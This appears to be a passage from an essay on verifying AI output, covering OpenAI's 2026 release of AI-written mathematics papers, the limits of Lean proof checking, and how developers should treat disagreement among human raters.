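For some work, a computer can do much of the checking. Programmers can run code against tests, though the tests cover only what someone thought to include. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

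OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group of results without Lean proofs.

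Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs in October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November, but it may be out of date because OpenAI had promised to add more. An OpenAI representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures do not quite match, perhaps because they count different things. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

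The three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts reflect only the errors that came to light within a day, so they do not give an error rate. Experts' reports do not give one either, because experts choose manuscripts that interest them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a Lean proof. A random sample would be more informative. If specialists checked 30 randomly chosen manuscripts without Lean proofs and found no errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of such manuscripts were wrong.

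Machine checking is especially valuable when a system attempts many problems. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. Reviewers who accept every correct proof and catch 95% of the wrong ones would still accept 180 wrong proofs, or 31% of all the proofs they accepted. A checker that rejects every invalid step would reject all 180. The actual numbers for OpenAI's model are unknown, and a model can also return no proof instead of a wrong one.

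Lean checks the proof that someone has written in Lean, which may not be the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17 (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then showed that the Lean proof and the written proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies specific differences, such as a step where the Lean proof takes out the square of a factor and the paper takes out its fourth power.

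Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but anyone who studies the written paper relies on an argument that no computer has checked. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, asks whether the Lean versions of the October results can be trusted either.

A Lean proof can also be valid but establish less than its publisher claims. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The physicists overseeing the proof later released the Lean code with their own assessment. Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly rules out. If Woit is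 right, the announcement was misleading even if the code is correct.

A proof checker also does not test whether a result is new or whether a paper credits earlier work. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, and the company said it had helped formalize the proofs in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A reader would have to know those papers to notice the omission.

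With machine checking, experts therefore no longer need to verify thousands of steps, but they must still check that the definitions and the theorem mean what people think they mean. The volume of checked mathematics is growing quickly. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is roughly 2,000 lines per page, so people will have to trust the computer to check most of it. There is no comparable check for advice to a patient or a reply to someone in distress.

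### Disagreement as error or as information

When raters disagree, developers usually average their ratings, which treats the disagreement as noise. Some researchers think this throws away information. Jafari and colleagues, for example, describe the psychiatrists' disagreement as a contested signal and recommend training methods that preserve it.

The evidence for noise is strongest where experts contradict themselves, as pathologists often did when diagnosing atypia. Differences in clinical philosophy don't explain why one person gives two verdicts on the same slide, or why a doctor overlooks a lesion and admits it once a colleague points it out. Developers can average away or correct such errors without losing anything of value.

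Other disagreements follow a pattern, as many did among the federal judges of 1981. Jafari and colleagues cite similar results from AI research. In DICES, a set of safety ratings, demographic differences between raters predicted much of the disagreement. The CrowdTruth project found that disagreement is often a sign of an ambiguous item rather than a careless rater. Gordon and colleagues found that experts often add new disagreements based on their professional perspectives, so consulting them does not necessarily settle such disputes.

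Disagreement can be predictable without being legitimate. An examiner who always marks harshly is predictable, and so is a prejudiced rater. A pattern shows that the disagreement isn't random, but someone still has to decide whether the reason for it is good.

Keeping every rating can prevent a bad decision, although a developer must still choose between replies because a chatbot can send only one to a person in crisis. Suppose nine raters give a reply 5 out of 5 and the tenth gives it 1, having noticed that it describes a lethal method. The reply averages 4.6, so a developer who looks only at averages would choose it over a safe reply that five raters score 4 and five score 5, for an average of 4.5.

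The best way to use disagreement also depends on the task. Someone searching for errors benefits from checkers that find different errors, as Litvak's pooled systems did, and would lose that benefit by keeping only the errors that most checkers found. A developer who needs a stable score for each reply has more reason to average the scores.

Researchers could often find out why raters disagree. They can show raters the same reply again some weeks later, and if the raters change their verdicts, much of the disagreement is noise. They can add missing facts, such as the user's age, and if the raters then agree, the original item was ambiguous. If the raters repeat their verdicts, know the same facts and still disagree for reasons they can explain, the developer has to choose between the raters' principles.
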